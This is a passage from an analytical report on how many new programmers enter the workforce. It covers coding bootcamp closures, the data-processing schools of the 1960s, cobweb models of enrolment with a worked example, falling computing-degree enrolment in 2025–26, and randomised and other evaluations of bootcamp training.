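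For 2025 and 2026, the evidence is mostly closures and schools' own statements, which can show whether the industry is growing or shrinking but not how many people it trains. A forecaster who needs a number for 2026 should use a wide range, and could narrow it by asking a fixed group of schools how many students start and finish each quarter. The number of starts would be more useful because it reflects a change in demand several months before the number of graduates does.

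### 2U's exit

2U's accounts provide some of the missing evidence. The company sold courses under the names of more than 50 universities, and Norden puts the number of its boot camp graduates since 2015 at over 96,000. Course Report's series leaves out these graduates, who average roughly 10,000 a year, more than half of the series' total for 2019.

The decline began well before the exit. 2U reported its boot camps together with executive education, in a segment whose revenue still grew by 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2023. 2U (2023) wrote off $134.1 million of the segment's value that quarter, but it reviewed that value because the company's own market value had fallen, so the write-off is weak evidence about student demand. The next two quarters give clearer evidence. Segment revenue fell by 3 per cent in the third quarter, which 2U (2023) attributed mainly to lower enrolment in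 coding boot camps. It fell by 7 per cent in the fourth, for the same main reason, according to On EdTech's *2U's Potential End Days Becoming More Clear*. Growth in executive education partly offset the drop in both quarters, so the boot camps must have shrunk faster than the segment.

2U filed for bankruptcy in July 2024. Paul Lalljie, its chief executive at the time, said that the boot camps needed a redesign because 2U had built them for classrooms before the pandemic, but that the company had no immediate plans to drop them. Less than five months later, under new owners, 2U dropped them. On EdTech's *Sometimes It's Better to Walk Away* points out that 2U closed the business instead of selling it, although it had paid the equivalent of $926 million in 2024 dollars for it. Either nobody wanted to buy the business or 2U thought a sale wasn't worth the trouble.

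The provider announced its exit about 15 months after the quarter in which its enrolment visibly fell. Forecasters who track a large provider's enrolment can therefore get more than a year's warning of a closure, whereas a count of open schools would not have shown a problem until December 2024.

No single cause explains the whole $926 million. Norden named generative AI as one of the pressures, but 2U also had debts to restructure and courses designed for another format. On EdTech adds poor student outcomes, lawsuits and the risk to universities that put their names on courses they didn't run. Inside Higher Ed lists shorter courses and changing demand for staff alongside AI.

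Not every university gave up bootcamps when 2U did. On the day of 2U's announcement, Rutgers (2024) said it would restructure its bootcamps in 2025 and give current students more help after graduation, including individual career guidance and a skills assessment.

### Which schools blamed AI

Momentum, a school in Raleigh, North Carolina, that closed in 2024, gave the most direct account of AI as a cause. It had placed 400 graduates with 120 companies in six years. Its co-founder, Jessica Mitsch Homes, told Axios (*Triangle coding bootcamp closes, citing AI*) that the school had prepared for a hiring downturn and would not have closed for that reason alone. But during 2023, companies began telling her they weren't hiring because AI had automated much of their entry-level work.

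This is better evidence than a general complaint about the market, because Homes separated the two causes and described what employers had said. But it is still second-hand, and a company that is short of money may prefer to tell a school that AI has made beginners unnecessary. The other causes of the hiring slump were also all present in the same months. Momentum placed only about 67 people a year, so losing a few regular employers could have been enough to close it.

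In their August 2025 bankruptcy filing, Lighthouse Labs and its owner, Uvaro, instead attributed their collapse to government contracts and other sales that never arrived. AI may have reduced those sales, but the companies did not name it as the cause. Lighthouse Labs, a Canadian school, had trained people since 2013, and Uvaro, a workforce training company, had bought it in January 2025. When they filed, Lighthouse Labs had about $230,000 in assets and more than $3 million in debts.

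Allison Baum Gates, an investor who was an early employee of General Assembly, told a reporter in 2025 that bootcamps were already in decline and that AI was "the nail in the coffin". The closure rate before 2020 supports her claim that the decline had already begun. Her claim about AI is harder to test, because a school weakened by high costs might fail after any further drop in enrolment.

Rapid growth was a poor guide to which schools would last. Career Karma's 2023 edition listed Kenzie Academy and Codeup among the fastest-growing bootcamps and suggested that accreditation had helped both. At Kenzie, 72 per cent of all graduates to date had finished in 2021 or 2022. The 2024 edition lists both schools as closed. Their growth may have made them vulnerable, as in the invented campus, because a school that hires for a boom has more to pay for when the boom ends.

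### What the survivors teach

General Assembly had the most graduates in Career Karma's 2024 ranking. The ranking classified 283 programmes by field. Software engineering and web development were still the largest field, with 110 programmes, ahead of data with 59 and cyber security with 32. Another 29 taught AI or machine learning, up from almost none two years earlier. Some existing courses also changed. Hack Reactor, for example, added an introduction to GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code.

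Since then, several schools have moved away from beginners. Codesmith, founded in Los Angeles in 2015, closed its in-person courses in 2024 and introduced an AI leadership programme for mid-career software engineers the next year. General Assembly's new AI courses also attract people who already have careers. 2U's first replacements for its boot camps, developed with Columbia University's engineering school, include short certificates in Python and machine learning.

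A school that switches to teaching existing engineers new skills still appears in a count of open schools, and its enrolment may even rise, but it no longer adds new programmers to the workforce. A forecast of entrants should therefore count only students who have never worked as programmers.

Schools that still train beginners increasingly rely on someone other than the student to pay. Codesmith runs a 42-week course for New York City residents with public funding. Zip Code Wilmington has a $4.5 million grant from Delaware to retrain more than 200 residents between 2022 and 2025, or up to about $22,500 each. Public money makes a school less dependent on applicants' confidence, but it can fail to arrive, as Lighthouse Labs found. It also makes part of the future supply of entrants depend on city and state budgets, which have little to do with AI.

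Income share agreements have nearly disappeared. Career Karma found them at 23 per cent of schools in its 2023 edition and 5 per cent in the next, and links the decline to controversies such as the federal case against the bootcamp BloomTech. At the schools that remain, more of the risk of a bad job market now falls on students instead of the school, so applicants may react more strongly to bad news about hiring.

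### The data-processing schools of the 1960s and 1970s

Bootcamps are too recent to show how such an industry ends, but an earlier generation of schools can. In the 1960s, American companies were buying computers faster than they could find people to program them, and private "electronic data processing" (EDP) schools offered to train programmers in a few months. Miltner compares the two industries using 257 newspaper and magazine articles, along with government reports and one school's brochures.

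The schools could advertise with forecasts that the country would need anywhere from 300,000 programmers by 1970 to a million by 1975. One school promised salaries of $8,000 to $12,000 a year. The Electronic Computer Programming Institute (ECPI) told applicants that they needed no mathematical background and filled its brochure with photographs of women and Black graduates at work. Some students paid $6,000 to $11,700 in 2021 dollars, compared with about $14,000 for an average bootcamp.

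Many EDP students had only finished high school, whereas most bootcamp students already have a degree and several years of work experience. A former instructor described factory workers who felt trapped and parents who wanted something better for their children. An EDP student whose course didn't lead to a job had less to fall back on, and nothing else on a CV to reassure an employer.

Employers mostly did not want the graduates. A report that a congressman read into the record in 1968 found that 90 per cent of computer hardware companies refused to consider them, and that it was very hard to become a programmer without a degree. Companies did need programmers, but they were training relatively few beginners and could choose among many applicants. Black trainees fared worst, and instructors at one programme watched some who had learned advanced skills get rejected outright or receive offers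 far below the normal salary.

Half a century before AI could write code, a shortage of programmers did not create jobs for everyone who could learn to program, because employers were short of experienced people. The number of unfilled programming jobs is therefore a bad predictor of how many newly trained people will find work.

The closures clustered, as they did in 2017. Several schools shut abruptly in 1969 and 1970, leaving hundreds of students partway through their courses. Regulators responded more slowly, with the Federal Trade Commission acting in 1974 against several companies, including two ECPI branches, over advertising for courses that it called "virtually worthless". One of the companies, Lear Siegler, sold its schools that year, and ECPI went into liquidation in 1976.

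We can't tell from Miltner's evidence how many people the schools trained or what share of them found jobs, and newspapers were more likely to investigate a fraud than a competent school. The comparison is more useful for establishing the order of events than their scale. It also suggests that bootcamps could recover after a decline. Despite the scandals, computer schools were busy again in the 1980s, when a weak economy sent people looking for new careers and the personal computer created new work for programmers.

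## Allowing for the delay in students' choices

When a bootcamp closes, it stops producing beginners within months, but a university will spend another four years graduating the students it admitted during a boom. The number of people looking for a first programming job can therefore keep rising after employers cut back, and keep falling after they start hiring again.

### The cobweb cycle

In what economists call a cobweb cycle, shortages and surpluses alternate because people choose their training by today's wages but finish it later. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains the steps. If demand for engineers jumps, as it did when the United States set up NASA in 1958, pay rises and employers complain of a shortage, because new engineers take years to train. The high pay attracts more students, who graduate together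 about four years later. Pay then drops, people start talking about a glut, and enrolment falls, which leads to the next shortage.

Poitras traces cobweb theory back to 1930 and describes its use in commodity markets. The labour economist Richard Freeman applied it to engineers in a 1971 book and revised the model in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, sets out the revised version, which comes down to two equations:

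first-year enrolment = *a*₁ × engineers' starting pay − *a*₂ × pay in other professions + *a*₃ × last year's enrolment

engineers' starting pay = −*c*₀ × new graduates + *c*₁ × research spending + *c*₂ × output of durable goods

The delay arises because students enroll four or five years before they graduate and affect anyone's pay. A large graduating class lowers starting pay, which discourages that year's school-leavers from enrolling.

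Freeman's original equations accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation between 1948 and 1967, but series that grow together often fit this well. The swings in enrolment are better evidence. First-year engineering enrolment rose from about 30,000 to 80,000 in the 1950s, dipped, recovered, slumped in the early 1970s and climbed to a record in 1982. Syverson extended the model to 1986 and found that research spending and relative pay helped explain these movements, but the number of young people didn't.

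Students also responded when pay fell. In the 1970s the market for new graduates weakened in most subjects but held up in engineering. *Implications of the Changing U.S. Labor Market for Higher Education* (Freeman, 1981) reports that starting pay for engineers rose from 1.23 to 1.64 times that of humanities and social science graduates. Enrolment grew in engineering and fell rapidly in teaching, where jobs were scarce.

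Engineering may be an extreme case. Kuehn and Salzman attribute its cycles to a long, prescribed curriculum and to skills that employers can't easily find elsewhere. Software employers have more alternatives, since most developers with degrees studied something other than computing. A shortage of computing graduates should therefore raise pay less than a shortage of engineering graduates would.

### A worked example

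Let *N* be the number of people, in thousands, who enter programming in a period, and *W* their starting pay in thousands of dollars. Employers' demand gives

*W* = 180 − 0.8*N*.

Students chose their course by the pay they saw when they enrolled, so the number of entrants, *N*, equals the previous period's pay, *W*. Both settle at 100, because 180 − 0.8 × 100 = 100.

Now demand falls, and the equation becomes *W* = 153 − 0.8*N*. The 100,000 people already in training still enter the job market, and their pay drops to $73,000. Only 73,000 people enrol after seeing that figure, so the next cohort earns $94,600. That attracts 94,600 entrants, and pay falls back to $77,300. Pay eventually settles at $85,000, with 85,000 entrants.

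Actual pay is $12,000 below $85,000, then $9,600 above it, then $7,700 below it, so each gap is 0.8 times the previous one. The 0.8 is the product of two responses. Each extra thousand entrants lowers pay by $800, and each extra $1,000 of pay brings in a thousand more entrants. The swings die out if this product is less than one, stay the same size if it is exactly one, and grow if it is more than one. If each extra thousand entrants lowered pay by $1,250 and the resting point were still $85,000, pay would go from $66,250 to $108,400 and then to $55,700. Swings like these could not last long in a real market, since students would stop relying on the latest salary.

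The swings die out when employers respond to pay more strongly than students do. High demand elasticity helps because employers will then hire a large cohort after only a small pay cut.

### What foresight does to the swings

The main objection is that students aren't so short-sighted. Anyone who knows that high pay has drawn many students into a field can work out that pay will be lower by graduation. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) models the American market for engineers, with students comparing expected career earnings in engineering with those elsewhere. It found enrolment "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects, and a model with some forward-looking students fitted the data reasonably well.

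The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes how an earlier version of Ryoo and Rosen's study tested this. They tried assuming that students judge by future pay, past pay, a mixture of the two, or current pay alone. The last assumption produces the cobweb. Ryoo and Rosen concluded that students look ahead. In their model, a freshman is less likely to choose engineering when many students are already on the course, because those students will compete for the same jobs.

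The table shows how foresight changes the example. In the middle column, half the students expect the long-run pay of $85,000 and the other half expect the latest pay figure to last.

| Period after the fall in demand | All go by the latest pay | Half expect long-run pay | All expect long-run pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $73,000 | $73,000 | $73,000 |
| 2 | $94,600 | $89,800 | $85,000 |
| 3 | $77,300 | $83,100 | $85,000 |
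| 4 | $91,100 | $85,800 | $85,000 |
| 5 | $80,100 | $84,700 | $85,000 |

Students' foresight shrinks or removes the later swings, but the first drop is the same in every column because those entrants had enrolled before demand fell. A forecaster who accepts Ryoo and Rosen's evidence should still expect one cohort to fare badly after an unexpected fall in demand, but should be much less confident that a shortage will follow.

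Some reversal in enrollment can happen even when students reason well. In QuantEcon's *Rosen Schooling Model*, an online lecture that simulates Ryoo and Rosen's model, a rise in demand first attracts more students and later fewer than usual if extra engineers depress pay sharply. Majumdar and Shimmotsu (2006), in *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, found a similar pattern for science graduates in Canada after a one-off rise in research funding. After a permanent rise, the market adjusted fairly smoothly, with most of the adjustment taking two to eight years on top of the four years of study.

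### How students respond to pay and news

Later research supports a mixture of foresight and imitation. Long, Goldhaber and Huntington-Klein (2015), in *Do completed college majors respond to changes in wages?*, found that the majors of American graduates from 1982 to 2012 were most closely related to wages three years before graduation, when the students were freshmen. A cobweb requires students to respond to current pay in this way, although current pay is also a sensible forecast when pay changes slowly.

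The spectacular success of a few companies seems to mislead students more than ordinary pay does. Choi, Lou and Mukherjee (2026), in *Superstar Firms and College Major Choice*, found that after an industry produced a few star companies, many more students chose related subjects, even allowing for the industry's earlier wages and share returns. When those students graduated, entry-level pay in the industry was lower. An earlier version, *The Effect of Superstar Firms on College Major Choice*, found the same pattern using favourable news coverage instead of share prices. Students with good foresight would have expected others to respond to the same news.

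The response to job openings is also substantial. *Skills, Majors, and Jobs* (Conzelmann, Hemelt and colleagues, 2023) measures demand for each university's graduates by subject, using job advertisements and data on where its alumni live. It estimates that 1 per cent more demand leads to about 1.3 per cent more degrees, and that the response tends to grow with time. The 1.3 can't replace the 0.8 in the example, because it measures the response to demand, not pay.

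However, *The Changing Importance of Earnings in College Major Choice* (Huntington-Klein and Ackert, 2018) found that the link between earnings and choice of subject weakened between 1973 and 2013. Together, these studies make the middle column of the table the most reasonable starting point. The later swings in that column should be larger when news about an industry is unusually dramatic, as it has been about AI.

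### A short period and a long one

In the same example, if everyone chooses based on the latest pay, the swings take about three periods to halve. That is 12 years for a four-year degree, but 18 months for a bootcamp if the period from application to job search is six months. Even for people who need a year to change careers, it is only three years.

The length of training also affects how strongly sensible students should react to a temporary change in the job market. In QuantEcon's version of the model, how much a pay change matters to new students depends on how much of it will remain when they graduate. If the change fades by a fifth each year and students discount future earnings by about 5 per cent a year, 34 per cent of its value is left after four years and 87 per cent after six months. Bootcamp applicants therefore have good reason to react to a hiring slump that someone choosing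 a degree could reasonably ignore.

The same shock should therefore affect the two routes at different times. Bootcamp enrolment should fall first, followed within months by the number of bootcamp graduates. Degree enrolment should fall later, and the number of degrees awarded later still.

### Computing degrees after the dot-com crash and in the boom

The number of computing degrees awarded after the dot-com crash is consistent with this delay. The Nasdaq share index peaked in March 2000. The National Center for Education Statistics' count of computing bachelor's degrees kept rising until 2003–04, when it reached about 59,500. Most of that year's graduates would have started in the autumn of 2000, before the extent of the crash was clear. The count then fell by 36 per cent, to about 38,000 in 2008–09.

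The pattern in computing degrees fits a self-repeating cobweb less well. With a four-year delay, peaks should come every two periods, or eight years apart, but the 1985–86 peak of about 42,000 degrees came some 18 years before the next one. Degrees seem to follow large changes in the industry after a delay rather than generate a regular cycle, so the date of the last peak is a poor guide to the date of the next.

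The boom of the 2010s is harder for the cobweb model to explain. Bachelor's degrees more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23, so each graduating class should have lowered pay and discouraged the next, but enrolment kept growing. Syverson had pointed out that there need not be a glut if demand grows fast enough to absorb each new class, and developers' pay did keep pace with other workers'. In the example, demand would have to rise by $800 for every extra thousand entrants to hold pay steady. A long boom can therefore hide the delay until demand stops growing, when several large classes are already at university.

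Bootcamps stopped growing much earlier, in about 2017, but largely because their campuses cost too much, so we can learn little about students from the difference in dates. The turn in 2022 is a better test because both routes faced the same fall in hiring.

Developer postings peaked in early 2022, and by the third quarter of 2023 enrolment had fallen at Alchemy Code Lab and 2U's boot camps. Degree enrolment kept growing nationally until 2025, when it fell by 8.1 per cent, ending about 15 years of growth, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Politis' *AI Anxiety Is Pushing College Students to Change Their Majors*. Bootcamp enrolment thus fell within about 18 months of the peak in postings, and degree enrolment after about three and a half years.

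The order is right, but the length of a degree can't fully explain the gap. A school-leaver choosing a course in 2023 could have read about the layoffs too. Part of the gap arises because enrolment figures combine several years of students. If a university has four equal classes and the first-year intake falls by 20 per cent, total enrolment falls by only 5 per cent. For total enrolment to fall by 8 per cent in a single year, the newest class would have to shrink by almost a third, unless older students were leaving too.

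The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that 85.0 per cent of bachelor's students who started computer science in autumn 2024 were still at college a year later, the lowest rate among the ten largest subjects. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes years of expansion followed by a sudden reversal. At Carleton, a small college in Minnesota, MarketWatch found 73 computer science students in the final year and 34 in the year below.

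### The fall of 2025 and 2026

The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that computing enrolment in spring 2026 was 8.4 per cent lower than a year earlier at four-year institutions and 11.2 per cent lower at two-year colleges. The decline was steeper by autumn. The centre's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), which gives early estimates from a panel of institutions, puts the yearly decline at 12.4 per cent for undergraduates at four-year institutions, 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges and 10.4 per cent for graduate students. Total college enrolment barely changed, so a general shortage of students doesn't explain the decline.

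If the 8.1 per cent fall in 2025 applies to roughly the same students, two years of decline have left four-year computing enrolment about a fifth below its 2024 level. Fewer degrees should follow over the rest of the decade. The decline has begun at Stanford, which awarded 70 fewer computer science bachelor's degrees in 2026 than in 2025, a drop of almost 14 per cent (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*). The 2026 graduates would mostly have chosen their subject by 2024, before national enrolment fell.

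Visa limits can't explain most of the undergraduate decline. Temporary visa holders earned about 9 per cent of computing bachelor's degrees in 2023, so losing all of them would have cut undergraduate enrolment by less than it fell in autumn 2026 alone. The National Student Clearinghouse also found that the number of international undergraduates across all subjects rose by 3.2 per cent in autumn 2025.

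Graduate enrolment is a poor measure of interest in programming, partly because visa holders earned 59.8 per cent of computing master's degrees. Losing about 17 per cent of them would account for the whole 10.4 per cent fall in graduate computing enrolment in autumn 2026. The previous autumn, graduate computing enrolment fell by 14.0 per cent, while international graduate enrolment in all subjects fell by 5.9 per cent. If computing had lost foreign students at that average rate, they would account for only about 3.5 of the 14 points, though computing may have lost them faster. New limits on federal graduate loans were another cause of the autumn 2026 fall, according to The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026).

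Caps on places distort the figures in a different way, because a department with 1,500 applicants for 1,000 places can lose a third of its applicants before its enrolment changes. Fortune (2026) reports that computing classes at Northwestern University sometimes lacked room for students from other subjects during the boom. The department has since doubled its staff, and now has fewer incoming majors and teaches more students from other subjects. Caps like these held down enrolment in the boom and probably hid the first part of the decline, but they can't explain a fall after departments have expanded. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, enrolment rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 a year later.

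Full courses can slow a whole profession's response. Syverson describes a study of lawyers by the economist Peter Pashigian, who found no cobweb, partly because the supply of new lawyers responded so slowly. A forecaster can see a change of interest earlier by counting applications and first-year students than by counting total enrolment. Two-year colleges usually admit nearly everyone who applies, so their decline of 12.3 per cent is hard to explain by capped places and points to falling interest.

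Interest in computing as a subject differs slightly from interest in programming work. Nearly 80,000 students had enrolled in data science and data analytics by autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, and both fields were growing. Some of these students would once have chosen computer science and may still become developers. A forecast that treated every missing computer science student as a missing programmer would exaggerate the fall in the supply of programmers.

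### Are students avoiding AI?

Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports a poll in which 16 per cent of students, and 25 per cent of technology students, said they had changed their subject because of AI. The poll doesn't establish whether those who changed were moving towards computing or away from it.

The enrolment evidence is mixed. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs scored more than 180 subjects by the risk that AI would displace their graduates, and found the first significant move away from risky subjects in 2025–26. Goldman's Pierfrancesco Mei said such shifts used to take a few years, partly because students waited to see how older classmates fared, and suggested that publicity about AI may have sped this one up.

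Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, reached a different conclusion. They grouped degrees by how many tasks in graduates' typical jobs AI could do or assist with. Enrolment in the most exposed group was 8 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2017, because growth in subjects such as engineering more than made up for the fall in computing. The two analyses measure different things, since AI can help with a task without replacing the person who does it. But if students were avoiding all subjects exposed to AI, enrolment in engineering should have fallen too. They seem to be reacting to news about programming jobs in particular, which includes layoffs as well as AI.

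Evidence from other countries is thinner. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a Dutch study, asked 80 high school students whether generative AI had changed their decision about studying computing. It had made the subject more attractive to 11 per cent and less attractive to 10 per cent. Each group was only eight or nine students, and they answered before the American decline reached its present rate, so the result is weak evidence about whether other countries will see a similar decline.

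### When demand moves again before graduation

The cobweb model suggests that graduates will be scarce and well paid in 2030 because enrolment is falling in 2026, but this forecast assumes that demand changes once and then stays constant. Under that assumption, the cohort in the worked example that enrolled during the slump earned $94,600, well above the $73,000 that had discouraged others from enrolling.

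Suppose demand moves again while those 73,000 students are still at university. If it falls by as much as before, to *W* = 126 − 0.8*N*, they will earn $67,600, less than the larger cohort before them. A second fall four-fifths as large as the first would cancel the rebound. If demand recovers fully, to *W* = 180 − 0.8*N*, they will earn $121,600. The same enrolment figures are therefore compatible with either a deep slump or a severe shortage.

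Students who started a four-year degree in September 2022 have lived through something like this. They enrolled months after job postings for developers had peaked and two months before the release of ChatGPT, and they graduated in 2026, when large employers were using AI to write a growing share of their code. Ryoo and Rosen credit engineers with foresight about other students' choices, but more of it would not have helped these students much, because they would have needed to foresee the technology.

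Rapid change also affects how much students should respond to changes in the job market. If each shift in demand is likely to reverse within a year or two, someone choosing a degree has little reason to react, because most of the effect will be gone by graduation. But if AI keeps reducing demand for beginners, today's pay overstates what new students will earn when they graduate, and even a large fall in enrolment may be too small. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate demand separately for each graduation year instead of using today's pay for all of them.

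Shorter training routes limit the damage from a wrong guess, because people considering a bootcamp can reconsider every few months, while most degree students commit only once or twice in four years. The National Academy of Engineering estimates that temporary visas also let the number of engineers adjust quickly, within about a year, which makes the cycles faster and the changes in pay smaller. If bootcamps stay small and visas become more expensive, a recovery in demand around 2030 would have to rely more on people who chose computing degrees in 2026, when enrolment was down by an eighth from a year earlier.

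## Estimating what a short course adds

Counting a bootcamp's graduates overstates how many programmers it creates, because some of them would have become programmers anyway. The earlier estimate of bootcamps' effect on pay assumed that either all or half of graduates became programmers because of the course. Controlled studies suggest a smaller share, perhaps a tenth to a fifth. None of these studies measured whether those graduates took jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants.

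### Why graduates' success proves little

People choose to apply to bootcamps, and the schools choose whom to admit, often with an entrance test. Most students already have a degree and a career. If one of them finds a programming job after a course, the course may have helped, or the student may have been able to get the job with free tutorials and a few more months. Schools' advertised results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

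Brookings' *Apprenticeships increase employment, earnings, and optimism in the technology sector* reports on a survey of 1,006 people who applied to LaunchCode, a non-profit school in St Louis, between 2017 and 2020, including 426 whom the school rejected. After allowing for whether applicants had previously worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), those accepted had an 81.5 per cent chance of working in STEM at the time of the survey, compared with 72.8 per cent for those rejected. The school therefore added at most 8.7 percentage points, and perhaps less, because it had rejected the people with lower test scores.

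A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning places by lottery, so that winners and losers differ only by chance and by the offer of a place. Where a lottery isn't possible, researchers can compare applicants just above an admission cut-off with those just below it, or match each student with a similar person who didn't attend. Matching is the weakest of these methods because it can only use recorded characteristics, which rarely include determination.

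### The evaluations

*Bridging Skills and Employment* (Freund, Novella and Rosas, 2025), a review for the Inter-American Development Bank, found only nine rigorous evaluations of bootcamps and similar courses. The table gives their main results in percentage points. Their definitions of a technology job range from any job that involves coding to any job in the technology sector.

| Programme | Comparison | Cost per student | Technology jobs | Any employment | Last follow-up |
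|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medellín | Lottery | $2,000 | No clear effect | No clear effect | 6–7 months after course |
| Argentina and Colombia | Lottery | $1,215 and $815 | +6.7 | −7.2 | 2–5 months after course |
| Peru, 400 hours | Lottery | $1,300 | +1.2 | No clear effect (formal jobs) | 9 months after course |
| Peru, 70 hours | Lottery | Not given | +0.2 | +0.5 (formal jobs) | 3 years after course |
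| Nigeria | Lottery | $600 | +1.7 | No clear effect | 2 years after course |
| Chile | Admission cut-off | $1,420 | Not given | +8 at 6 months, then faded | 12 months after start |
| Haiti | Not randomised | $6,000 | +33 | +34 | About a year after course |
| Netherlands | Matched applicants | €7,000 | Not measured | 8 more working days a month | 3 years after start |
| St Louis, first study | Entrance exam scores | $7,500 | +21.7 | Not given | 12 months |

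The studies that used lotteries found much smaller effects than those that used other methods. Study design can't fully explain the difference, because the programmes with the largest effects also cost more and placed students with employers, but it is a reason to trust the smaller estimates more.

### What the lotteries found

The trial in Medellín, Colombia, was too small to show whether the course raised employment. The 12-week course ran in 2016 for people aged 18 to 28, most of them from poorer districts and 82 per cent of them out of work. Mulas, Paradi-Guilford and colleagues report in *Coding Bootcamps for Youth Employment* that 903 people applied, 417 qualified and 120 got places. At the final survey, which 239 people answered, employment was 0.5 percentage points higher in the trained group, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the true effect could plausibly have been anything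 from about −10 to +11 points.

The lottery also didn't fully determine who was trained. About 140 people turned down a place, some because of short notice or a distant classroom, and the organisers offered those places to others from a randomly ordered list. Everyone in the trained group had therefore agreed to attend, while the control group had never had to decide. Mulas and colleagues couldn't tell which way this biased the result. Their tables also give identical estimates for starting a business and for getting a high-quality job, so at least one is probably a misprint. The report's summary suggests that bootcamps may improve access to high-quality jobs, but the trial doesn't support that.

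A larger trial tested a part-time course for women in Buenos Aires and Bogotá. *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment* (Aramburu, 2020), the trial's entry in a public registry, reports that the organisers offered 402 of 803 eligible applicants a place and a scholarship worth 60 to 80 per cent of the fee. Of the 402, 283 enrolled and 241 finished. The offer raised the share of women in jobs that involved coding by 6.7 points, or 28 per cent, which implies that the share was about 24 per cent in the control group and 31 per cent among those with an offer. Nearly four-fifths of the women with coding jobs in the second group would therefore have had one without the offer.

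Overall employment fell by 7.2 percentage points. For every 100 women who received an offer, about seven more had a coding job and about 14 fewer were doing other kinds of work. Freund and colleagues suggest that graduates may hold out for technology jobs instead of taking work they already qualify for. The follow-up ended too soon to show whether waiting helped them. Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak (2021), in a paper also called *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment*, concluded that the course made women more resilient to the downturn at the start of the pandemic. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with lower employment.

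Roughly a third of the control group joined another coding bootcamp, so the trial understates the effect of attending one. The offer raised the share of women who attended any bootcamp from about 33 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. If the other courses were just as good, dividing 6.7 points by that increase gives an effect of about 14 to 18 points for women who attended a bootcamp because of the offer.

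The same problem will affect any new trial of a programming course. A trial compares a place on the course with whatever the control group does instead, and the control group can now learn from an AI tutor. If AI makes studying alone more effective, the course's measured effect will shrink even if its students learn as much as before.

The two Peruvian trials used government records, which cover salaried jobs in the formal economy but miss freelancers and informal workers. The longer course offered about 400 hours of online training, and 60 per cent of those with a place completed it. It raised the share of people in skilled formal jobs by 1.5 percentage points and in entry-level technology jobs by 1.2 points. The government therefore had to offer about 83 places for each additional technology worker, at a cost of up to $108,000. In Argentina and Colombia, the cost was roughly $9,000 to $13,000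 for each additional woman in a coding job.

Some of the Peruvian courses raised formal employment and others lowered it, so the average effect was close to zero. Freund and colleagues attribute the losses to weak local demand for certain skills. The shorter, 70-hour course had an even smaller effect on technology jobs, but its gain of 1.2 points in skilled formal work was almost as large. This suggests that much of the benefit was outside programming.

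A program in Nigeria offered recent university graduates 85 hours of training in software and communication, but only 54 per cent of those chosen attended even one session. Two years later, they were 1.7 percentage points more likely to work in the technology sector than the control group, 6.4 per cent of whom worked there. Their overall employment and income hadn't changed. The long follow-up makes this useful evidence, because two years should have given anyone holding out for a better job enough time to find one.

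In the lotteries, then, training mostly moved people from one occupation to another. This is disappointing for a government that wants to reduce unemployment, but movement between occupations is the effect to measure when forecasting the number of programmers, and it was small.

### Early gains in Chile

Chile's Talento Digital programme offered 402 to 480 hours of training, which moved online during the pandemic. *Evaluación de Impacto Programa Talento Digital para Chile* (Neilson, Egaña and Humphries, 2024) compared applicants just above and below the shortlist cut-off. Six months after the course began, shortlisted applicants were about 8 percentage points more likely to have a formal contract, and their formal earnings were 113 per cent higher. That percentage includes people who went from no formal earnings to some, so it doesn't mean the typical worker's salary doubled.

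By 12 months the gains had faded, except in the region around the capital. In their summary, Neilson and colleagues mention 12-month gains only for women in that region. A course that only gets people hired sooner will have a large effect at first and none once people who didn't take it find work too. If that happened in Chile, a forecaster who used the six-month result would count people who would have found work without the course.

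The six-month effect is also surprisingly large given how few people took the course. Only 45 per cent of those shortlisted enrolled, and about half of the enrollees finished. If the whole gain came from people who finished, their chance of a formal contract must have risen by about 36 percentage points. Long waits between enrolment and the first class were associated with higher dropout, so a better-run programme might have trained more of the people it selected.

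The gains appeared mainly among people who had already studied something close to the subjects taught. Among people from other fields, the evaluation found effects only for those who had studied health. LinkedIn profiles suggested that participants were more likely to hold technology jobs, but Neilson and colleagues treat that as a correlation. A course that improves the job prospects of people who already have technical training adds fewer new programmers than its employment results suggest.

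### Courses with an employer attached

In Haiti, every graduate of a 16-week data analysis course went on to an internship of about five months. About a year after the course, graduates were 34 percentage points more likely to have a job than the comparison group, and their monthly incomes were 150 per cent higher. Three-quarters of the graduates with jobs were still at the company where they had interned. Freund and colleagues estimated the programme's rate of return at 10 to 16 per cent a year.

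The sample was small, however, and there was no lottery. Graduates were 39 percentage points less likely to be in formal education, so part of the employment gap arose because more of the comparison group were still studying. Some of those students may have earned more later.

The Dutch programme Make IT Work combined six months of full-time training in Amsterdam with six months of paid work at a company. *Make IT Work* (Vooren, Haelermans and colleagues, 2022) compared 250 participants with applicants who had passed the same aptitude test but had not started the course. The study was not a randomised trial, although Freund and colleagues list it as one. Participants earned less than the comparison group for up to nine months after the start, because they were studying instead of working or looking for work. They then earned about €500 a month more until the study ended at three years.

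Applicants needed a letter of intent from an employer to start the course. They met companies at an event lasting a few hours, and only 18 per cent of those who had passed the aptitude test started the training. Vooren and colleagues could control for test scores and age, but not for whatever impressed the companies in person. Some of the €500 may therefore reflect the employers' skill at picking people. The researchers also couldn't see whether participants worked in technology afterwards, so the study doesn't estimate how many programmers the course added.

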